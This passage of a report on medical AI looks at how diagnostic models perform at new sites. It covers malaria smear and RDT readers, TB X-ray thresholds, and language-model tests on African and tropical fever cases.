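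| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | +3.9 points |
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% | +5.6 points |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 points |

The AI's accuracy was 8.8 points lower outside the setting where it was developed, while the clinicians' was only 1.0 point lower. This contrast is the best reason to take the result seriously, because if the cases elsewhere had simply been harder, the clinicians' accuracy should have fallen by more.

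The studies in the second and third rows cover different models and different diseases, so comparing them still doesn't measure how a model's performance changes when it moves. A review that included a strong eye-disease model tested at home and a weak sepsis model tested abroad would show a gap even if neither model performed worse after moving. "Elsewhere" is also defined broadly, so a move from Beijing to Shanghai counts as well as one from Germany to India.

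Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because it depends on how common the disease is. A hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% would have an accuracy of 92.5% where a tenth of patients have the disease and 82.5% where half do. Clinicians with a sensitivity and specificity of 77% would be 77% accurate in both places. The model's advantage over them would therefore shrink by ten points, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Label shift could produce some of the gap that Chen and colleagues found in the same way, without any loss of discrimination.

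The review has limited relevance to fever models. About four-fifths of the AI systems it covered used scans, endoscopy, tissue samples or similar diagnostic inputs. Its literature search ended in January 2024, and it left out 339 of the 510 studies that met its standard of maturity because they did not report enough about patients or performance.

Chen and colleagues describe a "performance parity paradox", in which AI loses its advantage in underrepresented groups but remains comparable to clinicians. Their statistics do not establish that it remains comparable. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. This 5.5-point difference is larger than the AI's advantage across all studies, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.48) because so few studies contribute to it. Only 4.9% of the patient groups, about eight, came from such countries. The result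 is therefore compatible with both equal performance and AI that is much worse than the local clinicians. No study came from a low-income country, a group that includes Mozambique and Malawi.

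## Experiments with blood films, test strips and X-rays from different sites

An image model can fail at a new site even if the same diseases are equally common there, because the images may be made differently (acquisition shift). For example, a model trained on pale blood films may miss the parasites in a darkly stained one, and correcting its prior for disease prevalence would not help.

To make a blood film, a technician smears blood on a glass slide and stains it. The film then goes under a microscope, and in many projects someone photographs it by holding a phone to the eyepiece. The thickness of the smear, the strength of the stain, the lamp, the magnification and the camera settings all change the picture. The picture also depends on the type of film. In a thin film, the red cells lie in a single layer, so a reader can see parasites inside them. A thick film packs more blood into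 the same area, which helps to find rare parasites, but the individual red cells are no longer visible. The species of parasite also affects the picture, but that difference comes from the patient's infection, not the equipment.

Labels can differ even when the blood is the same. In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*, Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues (2026) had two microscopists, both certified by Ghana's malaria programme, examine films from the same 300 patients. One found malaria in 91 patients and the other in 68, while PCR detected it in 104. A model trained on the second microscopist's labels would learn to classify many infected films as negative.

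### A malaria model at four sites

Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, trained a model on 665 public images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model marks infected red cells in smartphone photographs of thin films, and an image counts as positive if at least one cell is marked. They then tested it on images from other patients in the NIH collection and on films from three hospitals, one of which, Hospital C, was in a malaria-endemic area.

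| Test site | Images | Infected cells found | Positive images flagged | Negative images not flagged | Images classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 300 | 80% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Hospital A | 311 | 39% | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Hospital B | 200 | 62% | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Hospital C | 59 | 52% | 91% | 49% | 81% |

At Hospital A, the model classified fewer images correctly than the 70% it would have scored by calling every image positive. Accuracy per cell barely reflected this failure, falling only from 99.1% to 97.9%, because nearly all red cells are uninfected and the model still classified those correctly.

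Guillon and colleagues explain that the model was less confident on unfamiliar images, and many infected cells therefore scored below its threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold might help at Hospital A but would probably make things worse at Hospital C, where the model already flagged half of the negative images. An image contains 200 to 400 red cells, and one false alarm makes it positive. At 200 cells per image, the model's error rates imply about one false alarm for every two NIH images and three for every two Hospital C images. Hospital C supplied only 15 negative images, so the 49% is very imprecise.

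Differences in stain and camera may not explain the whole drop. The NIH training images contain only one species of malaria parasite, so the model was also tested on species in the hospital films that it had not been trained on.

Retraining on the NIH images together with 671 images from Hospital A raised accuracy there from 66% to 92%. Adding just 20 images noticeably raised sensitivity, and 200 worked about as well as 671. Guillon and colleagues think a clinic in an endemic area could collect 200 fairly quickly, though someone would also have to mark the infected cells in them. Retraining helped little at the other hospitals. Accuracy per image stayed at 84% at Hospital B and rose from 81% to 84% at Hospital C. This fits the remark by Lasko and colleagues that data from a second site often fail to help at a third.

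Slides within one collection can differ almost as much as slides from different hospitals. A popular NIH dataset contains 27,558 pictures of single cells from only 200 patients. *EMFE* (2026) points out that cells from one slide share its stain and lighting, so a model can memorise the slide. It cites a study by Yu and others in which accuracy was 96.9% when cells from the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, and 78.0% when they could not.

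Moving to thick films is harder still. Igwezeke, Ugwuishiwu and colleagues (2026), in *MORPHA*, trained a classifier on those single cells and applied it to smartphone images from Uganda, most of which show thick films. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, fell from 0.97 to 0.58. Its average confidence on the Ugandan images was still 95%, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 48 percentage points. Confidence fell on new images in the four-site study but stayed high in this one, so a clinic can't count on low confidence as a warning.

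Part of this drop comes from the format, because the classifier was trained on images of single cells but tested on whole microscope fields. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the stain. But a second model, trained to locate parasites in whole fields of thin film, did even worse. It marked 375 objects in the Ugandan images, and only 2 matched any of the 14,409 that the dataset's annotators had labelled. High scores on thin films are therefore no evidence that a model will work on thick films, which many clinics use for routine diagnosis.

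### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Guillon and colleagues also trained a separate program to classify photographs as coming from either the NIH collection or Hospital A. It was right 95% of the time using only the centre of each image. This ability is harmless in itself but becomes a problem when developers pool data from sites with different rates of the disease.

The best-known case is a chest X-ray study of pneumonia that Zech and colleagues published in 2018. Their model could recognise which hospital an image came from and use that hospital's rate of pneumonia in its predictions. This can inflate a model's score. In an invented example, two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A program that checks only for the first hospital's label in the corner of the image, and scores X-rays with that label higher,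 has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled data. Its AUC within either hospital is 0.5, the same as guessing, and it would be useless at a third hospital.

A model could have taken a similar shortcut with the malaria data by using an image's source to guess the diagnosis, because 87% of the training images from Hospital A were positive, compared with 62% of those from the NIH. The retrained model doesn't seem to have relied on this, since it left 91% of the negative images from Hospital A unflagged. It probably helped that the model had to mark individual infected cells, a protection that models giving one answer per image lack.

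Fever records would be at least as vulnerable. If a developer pooled the Chongqing series, which has only one malaria patient, with the patients from Lubango, anything that identified the hospital, even the units of a blood test, would predict malaria very well. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal this problem, but Chongqing has too few malaria patients for that calculation.

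### Devices that depend on the slide, and one that makes its own

*Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022), the largest field test of automated microscopy, shows how poor slides affect results. It tested a scanning microscope on 2,250 slides from 11 countries, and none of the training data for the test came from the participating sites. The device counts objects that resemble parasites and classifies a thick film as positive if the ratio of that count to the number of white blood cells exceeds a preset limit. Its developers had chosen the limit to give a specificity of 90% on their own validation slides.

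Specificity was 85.1% at sites with mostly good slides but 51.5% at sites with poorer slides, where specks of stain and dirt pushed films without parasites over the limit for a positive result. Sensitivity was slightly higher at the sites with poorer slides (94.2% against 89.1%), partly because the same specks can make a result positive when the parasites themselves are missed. With malaria in 16.4% of patients, as in Lubango in September and October, a positive result would mean a 54% chance of malaria at the sites with mostly good slides and a 28% chance at the others.

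Expert microscopists read the poor slides without much trouble. Das and colleagues suggest this is one reason poor slide preparation persists, since laboratories had little need to fix a problem their staff could work around. All the sites had received training and a common manual, so ordinary clinics might well produce worse slides.

Another device, miLab, does not need hand-made slides. The user puts a small amount of blood into a cartridge, and the machine smears it, stains it with patches of gel, photographs it and checks the images for parasites. In principle, this removes most of the variation between technicians. But in *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution*, Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) found a specificity of only 66.7% at two health centres in Sudan in 2020, when they had expected about 96% from the developer's data. The machine flagged 26 of the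 78 patients who had no malaria by PCR. Specificity rose to 96.2% when the operators checked the flagged images themselves, so the software was misreading images that were good enough for diagnosis.

Later results are much better. *AI-supported automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis* covers 2,201 samples from Ethiopia and Ghana and reports a sensitivity of 96.3% for *P. falciparum* against expert microscopy and a specificity of 98.8% against PCR. In Ghana, Addae and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 99.0%, both against PCR. At a reference laboratory in a country without malaria transmission, *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings* found a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 89.4% against thin-film microscopy. The software may have improved since 2020, or the conditions may have been easier. Addae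 and colleagues, for instance, ran all their samples at one university laboratory, while the Sudanese team worked in rural health centres. Determining which explanation is right would require testing one software version at all these sites.

Differences in the reference test can also make a device's accuracy appear to differ between sites. In *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax*, miLab detected 96.3% of *P. falciparum* infections above 20 parasites per microlitre in Ethiopia and 74.6% in Ghana. But the researchers ran the reference PCR on dried blood spots in Ethiopia and on whole blood in Ghana. If PCR on whole blood found more of the low-density infections, miLab's measured detection rate would be lower in Ghana even if the device worked equally well in both countries.

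*Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* (Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten studies of such systems and reports a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 89.7%. That average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic, because specificity varied widely even for EasyScan GO alone. For half of the studies, the reviewers also questioned whether the patients resembled those in endemic areas, often because the patients were travellers or their images came from existing collections.

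### Why a test strip may travel better

A photograph of a malaria RDT is simpler than one of a blood film. Every strip of a given brand has the same layout. A control line shows whether the test has worked, and a second line appears at a known position if the strip detects malaria antigen. Both lines are photographed under the same light with the same camera, so software can use the control line as a reference for how a line looks in that picture. A blood film has no built-in example of a parasite for comparison, and software has to search thousands of cells for parasites, which specks of dye can resemble.

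The evidence fits this argument but doesn't prove it. In *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence-based electronic reader*, Lindblade, Ngufor and colleagues tested HealthPulse, a smartphone application that reads rapid diagnostic tests, at health facilities in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda in 2023. Research staff photographed the strips after health workers had used them, and a trained panel read the photographs. The application agreed with the panel on 96.8% of 106,877 images, and its sensitivity and specificity were both above 97%.

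It was much worse at detecting invalid tests and unreadable photographs. More than half of the strips it classified as invalid were not, and it detected fewer than 1% of the photographs that the panel considered unreadable. Its performance also varied by country, RDT brand and image quality.

Faint test lines caused the most trouble. The odds that the application recognised a positive result were 0.02 times as high when the line was faint as when it was clear. If it recognised 98% of clear positive lines, it would recognise about half of the faint ones. If 5% of positive strips had faint lines at one clinic and 30% at another, the application would then find about 96% of positives at the first and 84% at the second, even with the same software and phone. This could easily happen, because WHO (2025) warned users of all malaria RDTs that several brands had shown faint lines in patients with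 confirmed malaria. The delay before someone photographs the strip may matter too. According to *Are malaria rapid diagnostic test results stable over time*, manufacturers want users to read the result within 15 to 30 minutes.

HealthPulse's accuracy isn't comparable with the first row of results from Hospital A, because its developers had already adapted the application to each country. Lindblade, Mpimbaza and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting of malaria rapid diagnostic* that the developers trained it on laboratory strips, synthetic images and strips from South Africa, and then on photographs from the first two weeks in each study country. The application also asked staff to retake blurred pictures. The study therefore shows that the application can work well in four countries after some local training, but not how well it would work without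 any.

The same project found an annotation shift in the clinics' registers. Health workers wrongly recorded results as positive more often (5.1% to 7.3%, depending on the country) than as negative (0.7% to 3.7%). Lindblade and colleagues suspect that some workers recorded false positives on purpose, to justify giving antimalarials. In Côte d'Ivoire, the share of tests reported as positive fell by about 20% relative to comparison clinics after the researchers arrived. A model trained on those registers would have learned from labels that changed because researchers were present.

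### One threshold for tuberculosis X-rays

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis returns a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a patient needs a sputum test. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* separates two uses. In triage, patients come to a clinic with symptoms, and typically 10–20% have tuberculosis. In screening, health workers X-ray people who have not sought care, and fewer than 5% have it. Screening also finds disease at an earlier stage, so a threshold may not give the same sensitivity and specificity in screening as in triage.

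The figures below are invented, except for the frequencies of tuberculosis, which are within WHO's ranges. They are based on the assumptions that early disease gets lower scores and that people without tuberculosis have healthier lungs in screening than in triage.

| Per 1,000 people | Triage | Screening, same threshold | Screening, lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With tuberculosis | 150 | 20 | 20 |
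| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Cases found | 135 | 14 | 18 |
| False alarms | 255 | 147 | 294 |

Keeping the triage threshold would miss 6 of the 20 cases in screening. Lowering it would find 4 of those 6 but would also lead to 147 more unnecessary sputum tests. The choice depends on how many tests the programme can afford, so it can't be made from the score alone, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

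The evaluations that WHO reviewed avoided this difficulty by setting the threshold for each of three products to give 90% sensitivity and then comparing specificity. This was possible because the evaluators already knew which patients had tuberculosis. A new clinic doesn't know this, and software makers disagree on what it should do. Some recommend one universal threshold, and others recommend a different one for each setting.

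WHO leaves the choice of threshold to the user and expects that screening and triage may need different ones. WHO (2025) has kept its conditional recommendation that the software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over. It approved six products for screening in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment. Programmes that want to choose their own threshold can use the toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* and a chapter in a Stop TB Partnership guide.

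A thorough local calibration gives sputum tests to people with low scores as well as high ones, so that the cases the threshold misses can be counted. This is expensive where tuberculosis is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of three points takes about 100 cases, and if 2% of people have tuberculosis, finding that many means testing about 5,000 people. The Stop TB guide therefore covers iterative adjustment as well as full research studies. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure developed for a screening project in Manila and a study of whether it was feasible and acceptable there.

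### From a correct reading to a treated patient

None of these comparisons measured whether more patients recovered. In the HealthPulse study, health workers never received the application's answer, so it could not affect treatment. Even if they had received it, some would have ignored it. Lindblade and colleagues cite a review in which health workers gave antimalarials to 22% of patients with a negative RDT, and better software would not convince a health worker who distrusts the test.

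Even a correctly read test strip can give the wrong diagnosis. The panel judged photographs of the strips and did not check whether patients were infected. Some malaria parasites lack the antigen that most RDTs detect, and patients can test positive for two weeks or more after successful treatment. In both cases, the patient could get the wrong drug even if the application and the panel agreed perfectly. Tuberculosis software has a similar limitation, because a low score means only that the X-ray doesn't look like tuberculosis. The patient may have another lung disease that a radiologist would have noticed.

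The studies also left out many of the patients with the most to gain. Das and colleagues excluded people with severe malaria, and Abdel Hamid and colleagues excluded both the severely ill and children under five, the age group in which most malaria deaths occur.

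## Tests of language models on African and tropical cases

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of web pages, books and papers. It has no single source population like the 527 patients in Chongqing, but it does learn an implicit prior, a rough estimate of how common each disease is, from what people write. A disease that is common in clinics can still be rarely written about. A nurse who sees her twentieth case of malaria in a day doesn't publish it, while one patient with a baffling fever can become a journal article. Wealthy countries also produce far more medical writing per patient than Mozambique does.

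A clinic can't apply the usual prior correction to a language model, because the correction divides by the source prior, which nobody knows. But users can describe the place, the season and any test results in the prompt. A model that had learned how common malaria is in Lubango in May could adjust its answer without retraining.

Even with a test result, a model still needs information about how common malaria is where the patient is. Suppose an RDT has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. A positive result would then mean a 24% chance of malaria in Moshi, where 1.6% of fever patients have it, and a 96% chance in Lubango in May and June, when 55.5% do.

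Three questions about these models are easily confused: whether they do worse on African or tropical cases than on Western ones, whether they do better than local care, and whether they use local disease frequencies correctly. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

### Disease frequencies learned from text

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure the frequencies a model implies. Researchers can ask a question, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read the probability the model assigns to "yes" if its weights are public, or ask many times and count the answers if they are not. The team compared models with ten datasets on the US population, including health surveys that cover diabetes and asthma, and found that the models did poorly overall. English text covers the United States thoroughly,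 so there is little reason to expect the models to do better on Angola.

A model's answer may also depend on the language of the question. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) studied how biases in training text affect the disease frequencies that models imply for different groups of people, and found that the models lacked grounding in real-world data. It also found that later training meant to align the models did little to remove inconsistencies between languages. A model might therefore imply one frequency of malaria in English and another in Portuguese.

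However, a model's output doesn't always match how often words appear together in text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often online texts mention a disease within 100 words of a racial or ethnic group. Hispanic people appeared near tuberculosis less often than US figures for the disease would suggest. When asked to invent a patient with tuberculosis, GPT-4 made the patient Hispanic more often than the texts would suggest.

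In the *MoBayes* system, a language model handles the conversation and a separate program calculates the probabilities. *MoBayes* (2026) divided 49 diseases into common, medium and rare, and found that a language model working alone did much worse on the rare ones. The paper attributes this to the model giving too much probability to diseases that appear often in medical text. This could hurt patients with fever whose infection is common in their district but little written about.

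A model can also exaggerate a real difference. Depression and generalised anxiety are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so up to two-thirds of patients are women. According to *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), models made such patients female almost every time. A model that always gives the most likely answer turns a 60% share into 100%. Such a model could correctly estimate that malaria accounts for 55.5% of fevers in Lubango in May and June and still diagnose malaria in every case.

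Such errors can add up when models simulate patients. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models answer mental health questionnaires as members of different demographic groups. The 28,800 responses did not match the epidemiology of any real population.

### What changes when the prompt names a place

The most relevant experiment on location uses the TRINDs dataset, short for tropical and infectious diseases. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, started with 52 questions about 50 diseases. Each question describes an invented patient's symptoms, age, sex, location and risk factors, and the model must name the disease. The team then varied these details, mostly with the help of a language model, to produce 11,719 prompts.

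Gemini Ultra, a Google model, named the right disease in 61.5% of the original 52 cases. MedLM Medium, which Google had specialised for medicine, did so in 47.9%. Gemini's accuracy fell to 46.8% with the symptoms alone, and to 46.0% when a researcher translated the full questions into French. The lower accuracy in French is a concern for much of West and Central Africa.

The team then changed each patient's location to San Francisco, where the diseases are less likely, but kept the same answer key. Accuracy fell, though least when the prompt also gave the symptoms and risk factors. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse diagnosis, because if someone in San Francisco has the symptoms of a tropical disease and no history of exposure, another diagnosis is often more likely. A model that ignored location would have kept its score, so Gemini's answers did depend on location. They probably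 changed in the right direction, but the test doesn't measure whether they changed by the right amount.

Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, compared the direction of changes in models' diagnoses with how common chronic kidney disease actually is in each country. They took 156 people from a Bangladeshi survey whom two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had both classified correctly, and changed only the country in the prompt. Qwen3 identified all 65 people with kidney disease when the prompt placed them in Canada or the United States, but only 50 when it placed them in Norway or Iceland. It identified more when the prompt named Finland (59), where the disease is relatively rare, than when it named Tonga, Mauritius or the Maldives (53 to 55), where it is relatively common. Mistral's diagnoses hardly changed, except that it diagnosed kidney disease in 20 of the 91 people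 without it when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates.

The design exaggerates the harm a little, because Munira and Kabir kept only the people whom both models had classified correctly when they were described as Bangladeshi, so any change could only make the results worse. The prompts left out the blood test that measures kidney function, so a good model should give a somewhat higher probability of disease in countries where the disease is more common. Qwen3's answers changed without following that pattern, which is worse than not changing at all.

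Users may also reveal a location without meaning to. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash (released in May 2026) the same case in six languages. The patient was a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea. Each entry in the table shows how often the model recommended an emergency room in 30 runs.

| Language of the prompt | No location given | Patient is in the United States |
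| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the illness about equally severe in every language. When Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30% to 7%, and in Mumbai it fell to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and then follows that country's usual medical practice. If so, a nurse in Mozambique who writes in Portuguese might get advice meant for Brazil or Portugal.

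The theory that language acts as a clue to the country doesn't explain all the differences between languages. When the prompt stated that the patient was in the United States, the rates still ranged from 40% to 97% across the six languages. The experiment also used a single case, and no doctors judged which advice was right, but it does give a good practical reason to state the patient's location in every prompt. Wong's results don't show whether the model then applies the right disease frequencies, because they concern where patients should go for care.

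### African questions compared with American ones

*AfriMed-QA*, the largest test of medical knowledge from Africa, contains 15,275 questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries, including about 4,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) tested 30 models on it. Accuracy on the exam questions written by experts ranged from 17% for Gemma 2B, the smallest model, to 79% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 8.9 percentage points lower on these questions than on questions from the US medical licensing exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.6 points lower and Gemma 2B 15.5 points lower.

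Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from mainly Western training data. They point out that the answers to African questions can depend on which drugs are available, how a rash looks on dark skin, or how late patients usually seek care. But two exams can also differ in difficulty. Within AfriMed-QA, the models did better on questions that mention an African place than on those that don't, apparently because trainees wrote most of the former and made them easier. If who wrote the questions can matter more than geography within one dataset, it could also explain part of the gap between two datasets.

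In a Brazilian test, language models were no less accurate on tropical diseases than on all cases combined. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) used published case reports, 219 of them about tropical diseases in Brazil. In Portuguese, OpenAI's o3-mini diagnosed 60.6% of the tropical cases correctly and 55.8% of all cases. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the figures were 60.1% and 54.1%. The paper attributes this result to training text that covers diseases such as dengue and Chagas disease well.

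Malaria also has a vast literature, so models probably recognise a typical case well. The gap in AfriMed-QA, to the extent it is real, may have more to do with local practice than with identifying tropical diseases. But case reports can't show how well models handle everyday fevers, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

### Models compared with local clinicians

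Three studies published in 2026 compared language models with African clinicians. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues) used questions from Rwandan community health workers, about a fifth of which concerned malaria. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues) used cases written by Kenyan nurses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues) used inpatient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg.

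| | Rwanda | Kenya | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material scored | 506 questions | 507 written cases | 300 patient records |
| Date | questions collected from December 2024 | models run July–August 2025 | models run late 2025 |
| Best model | Gemini 2 Flash | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Clinicians | general practitioners and nurses | 51 doctors, over half with less than a year's experience | the hospital's own ward doctors |
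| Model's lead on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.8 points over general practitioners, averaged over 11 criteria | 2.0 points for medical knowledge | 0.6 points for diagnosis |

The South African figure comes from 139 records chosen mostly at random. Bassett and colleagues picked the other 161 because the models' answers had differed from the ward's.

The comparisons in Rwanda and Kenya gave the models one advantage, because models write long, orderly answers, while the Kenyan doctors wrote theirs by hand in 10 to 15 minutes. Rutunda and colleagues think their evaluators preferred the more comprehensive answers. The Rwandan general practitioners scored 4.0 for avoiding irrelevant material but 3.4 for including everything important. Length is unlikely to explain the models' whole lead. The Kenyan evaluators, who did not know who had written each answer, also thought the doctors' advice could cause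 more serious harm (3.2 against at least 4.3 for every model, where higher is safer).

Switching from English to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, lowered the scores of four of the models by only 0.15 points on average, and they still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable. The Kenyan prompt included instructions to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to follow local guidelines, so the Kenyan results show what a model can do when the prompt specifies the setting.

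Neither study can show how patients would have fared. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with live patients in Kenya.

The South African comparison is closer to real care. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of the 300 patients. Ten models made diagnoses from the patients' histories, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. A jury of three language models then scored these diagnoses and the ward's against the reference. GPT-5.1's diagnosis scored higher than the ward's in at least 79% of cases, and every model's did in at least 62%. *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, the team's August version, gives a range of 60–80%. Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of diagnoses could have led to serious harm if followed, compared with 22% of the ward's.

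The results reduce the concern about using language models as judges. The jury agreed with the specialists' scores better than a second panel of doctors did, and its members showed no bias towards their own diagnoses. In 20 cases where the models and the specialists disagreed most, more senior doctors made a new diagnosis after seeing both sides. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists against these new diagnoses, so some of the models' apparent errors were probably errors in the reference.

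A bigger limitation is that the models were given a completed file. The ward's doctors had already examined the patient and chosen the tests, and a model that also had to choose the tests would have a harder task. Bassett and colleagues also excluded patients who had not received the essential investigations for their suspected condition, such as a chest X-ray for pneumonia. A rural hospital would have many such patients. The radiology reports given to the models were at first too small to read, and correcting this mistake raised scores by about 6% on average. Scores would probably be somewhat lower in hospitals without a radiologist to write reports.

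The results don't contradict the gap in AfriMed-QA, because a model could do worse on African questions than on American ones and still be better than the care available. This would be true if it answered 88% of American questions and 79% of African ones correctly, while an overworked junior doctor answered 60% of the African ones correctly. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) reports both results for the same cases, from Google's work on TRINDs. Gemini 1.5 did worse on them than on US exam questions but better than the best of seven experts in tropical disease or public health. Only a hypothetical team, given a point whenever any of the top five experts was right, scored higher.

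For a clinic with no specialist, the comparison with local care matters more, and on that comparison the evidence favours the models. But this evidence comes from written answers and complete files, and none of the three studies reports separate results for patients with fever.

### A fever test from Nigeria

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a nurse at a rural health post. It tested models on 200 synthetic fever patients, generated using statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State in April 2026. Each prompt gave the patient's symptoms, vital signs and malaria RDT result, if there was one. The model had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment at the health centre.

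| Source of the answers | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% |
| Always "refer now" | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% |

Half the patients were emergencies, so a program that refers everyone immediately would be right half the time. Two of the Llama models did worse than that. The two lowest-scoring models discussed the cases sensibly but scored poorly because they rarely gave an answer in the required form.

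Gabriel and colleagues emphasise that no model chose treatment at the health centre for any of the 100 emergencies. This is reassuring for Claude and the Llama models, but it is a weak test of safety. A model that always answered "refer now" would also pass, as would one that gave no usable answer, because the scoring counted unreadable answers as safe. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure unnecessary referrals, which could be a serious problem in an ordinary clinic. The children in Manhiça made about 29 outpatient visits for every hospital admission, and a model that referred most outpatients would overwhelm the hospital.

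The reference answers are also uncertain. One author set them without a panel of doctors to check them, and the paper gives the number of patients suitable for local treatment as 40 in one place and 47 in another. The same author founded Iyawo, a clinical product that runs on Claude Sonnet, the best-scoring model. That doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to want independent reference answers. Every model received the same prompt, so the experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that systems with built-in clinical guidelines do better than general models.

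### Whether models use local frequencies correctly

None of the tests of African or tropical cases measures this directly. Most of them check whether the model's final answer is right, and a model can often reach the right answer from the symptoms alone. In TRINDs, nearly every disease appears once in the original questions, so a model can't score higher by using the fact that malaria is far more common than sleeping sickness. IyàwóBench has a more realistic mix, but it covers only one state and two weeks of the year, so it can't show whether a model would adjust to another place or season.

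A better test would use surveys in which researchers tested every patient for malaria. A team could describe the Lubango patients to a model, state the city and month, withhold the smear results and ask for the probability of malaria. The model's answers should average about 16% for September and October and 56% for May and June. Its answers for the Moshi patients should average below 2%. The team could then remove the place and date from the prompts to see how much the model had relied on them.

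Even a model trained on the local surveys could fail this test, because the surveyed clinics may be unusual for their region, as those in Njombe probably were. Clinicians who know their clinic's share of positive tests could put it in the prompt, but these studies did not examine whether models would use it correctly.

The tests also used older models, so their scores are a limited guide to how current models perform. The newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026, which Wong tested on a single case unrelated to fever. The best model in IyàwóBench dates from September 2025. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nigerian health workers, appeared in November 2026 but evaluates ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old. In AfriMed-QA, each new GPT model scored well above the one before, so models from late 2026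 would probably do better on the exam questions. Exam scores don't measure how well models estimate local malaria frequency, so it is harder to guess whether those estimates have improved.

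## What deployments and trials in clinics show

A model that answers written questions well can still fail in a clinic, where staff have to collect the data, wait for the answer and decide whether to act on it. An early example was Google's system in Thailand, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use at eleven clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two clinics had a room that staff could darken, and bright light shrinks the pupils, which spoils the picture. The developers had set a strict image-quality standard to avoid wrong answers, and patients whose images failed it had to see a specialist elsewhere. Slow internet connections delayed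 other results.

The problem was mainly how the clinics captured the data. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a later test of the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists, and both had about 95% specificity. It therefore seems to have worked well on Thai patients when the pictures were good enough.

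### Language-model advice in Nairobi

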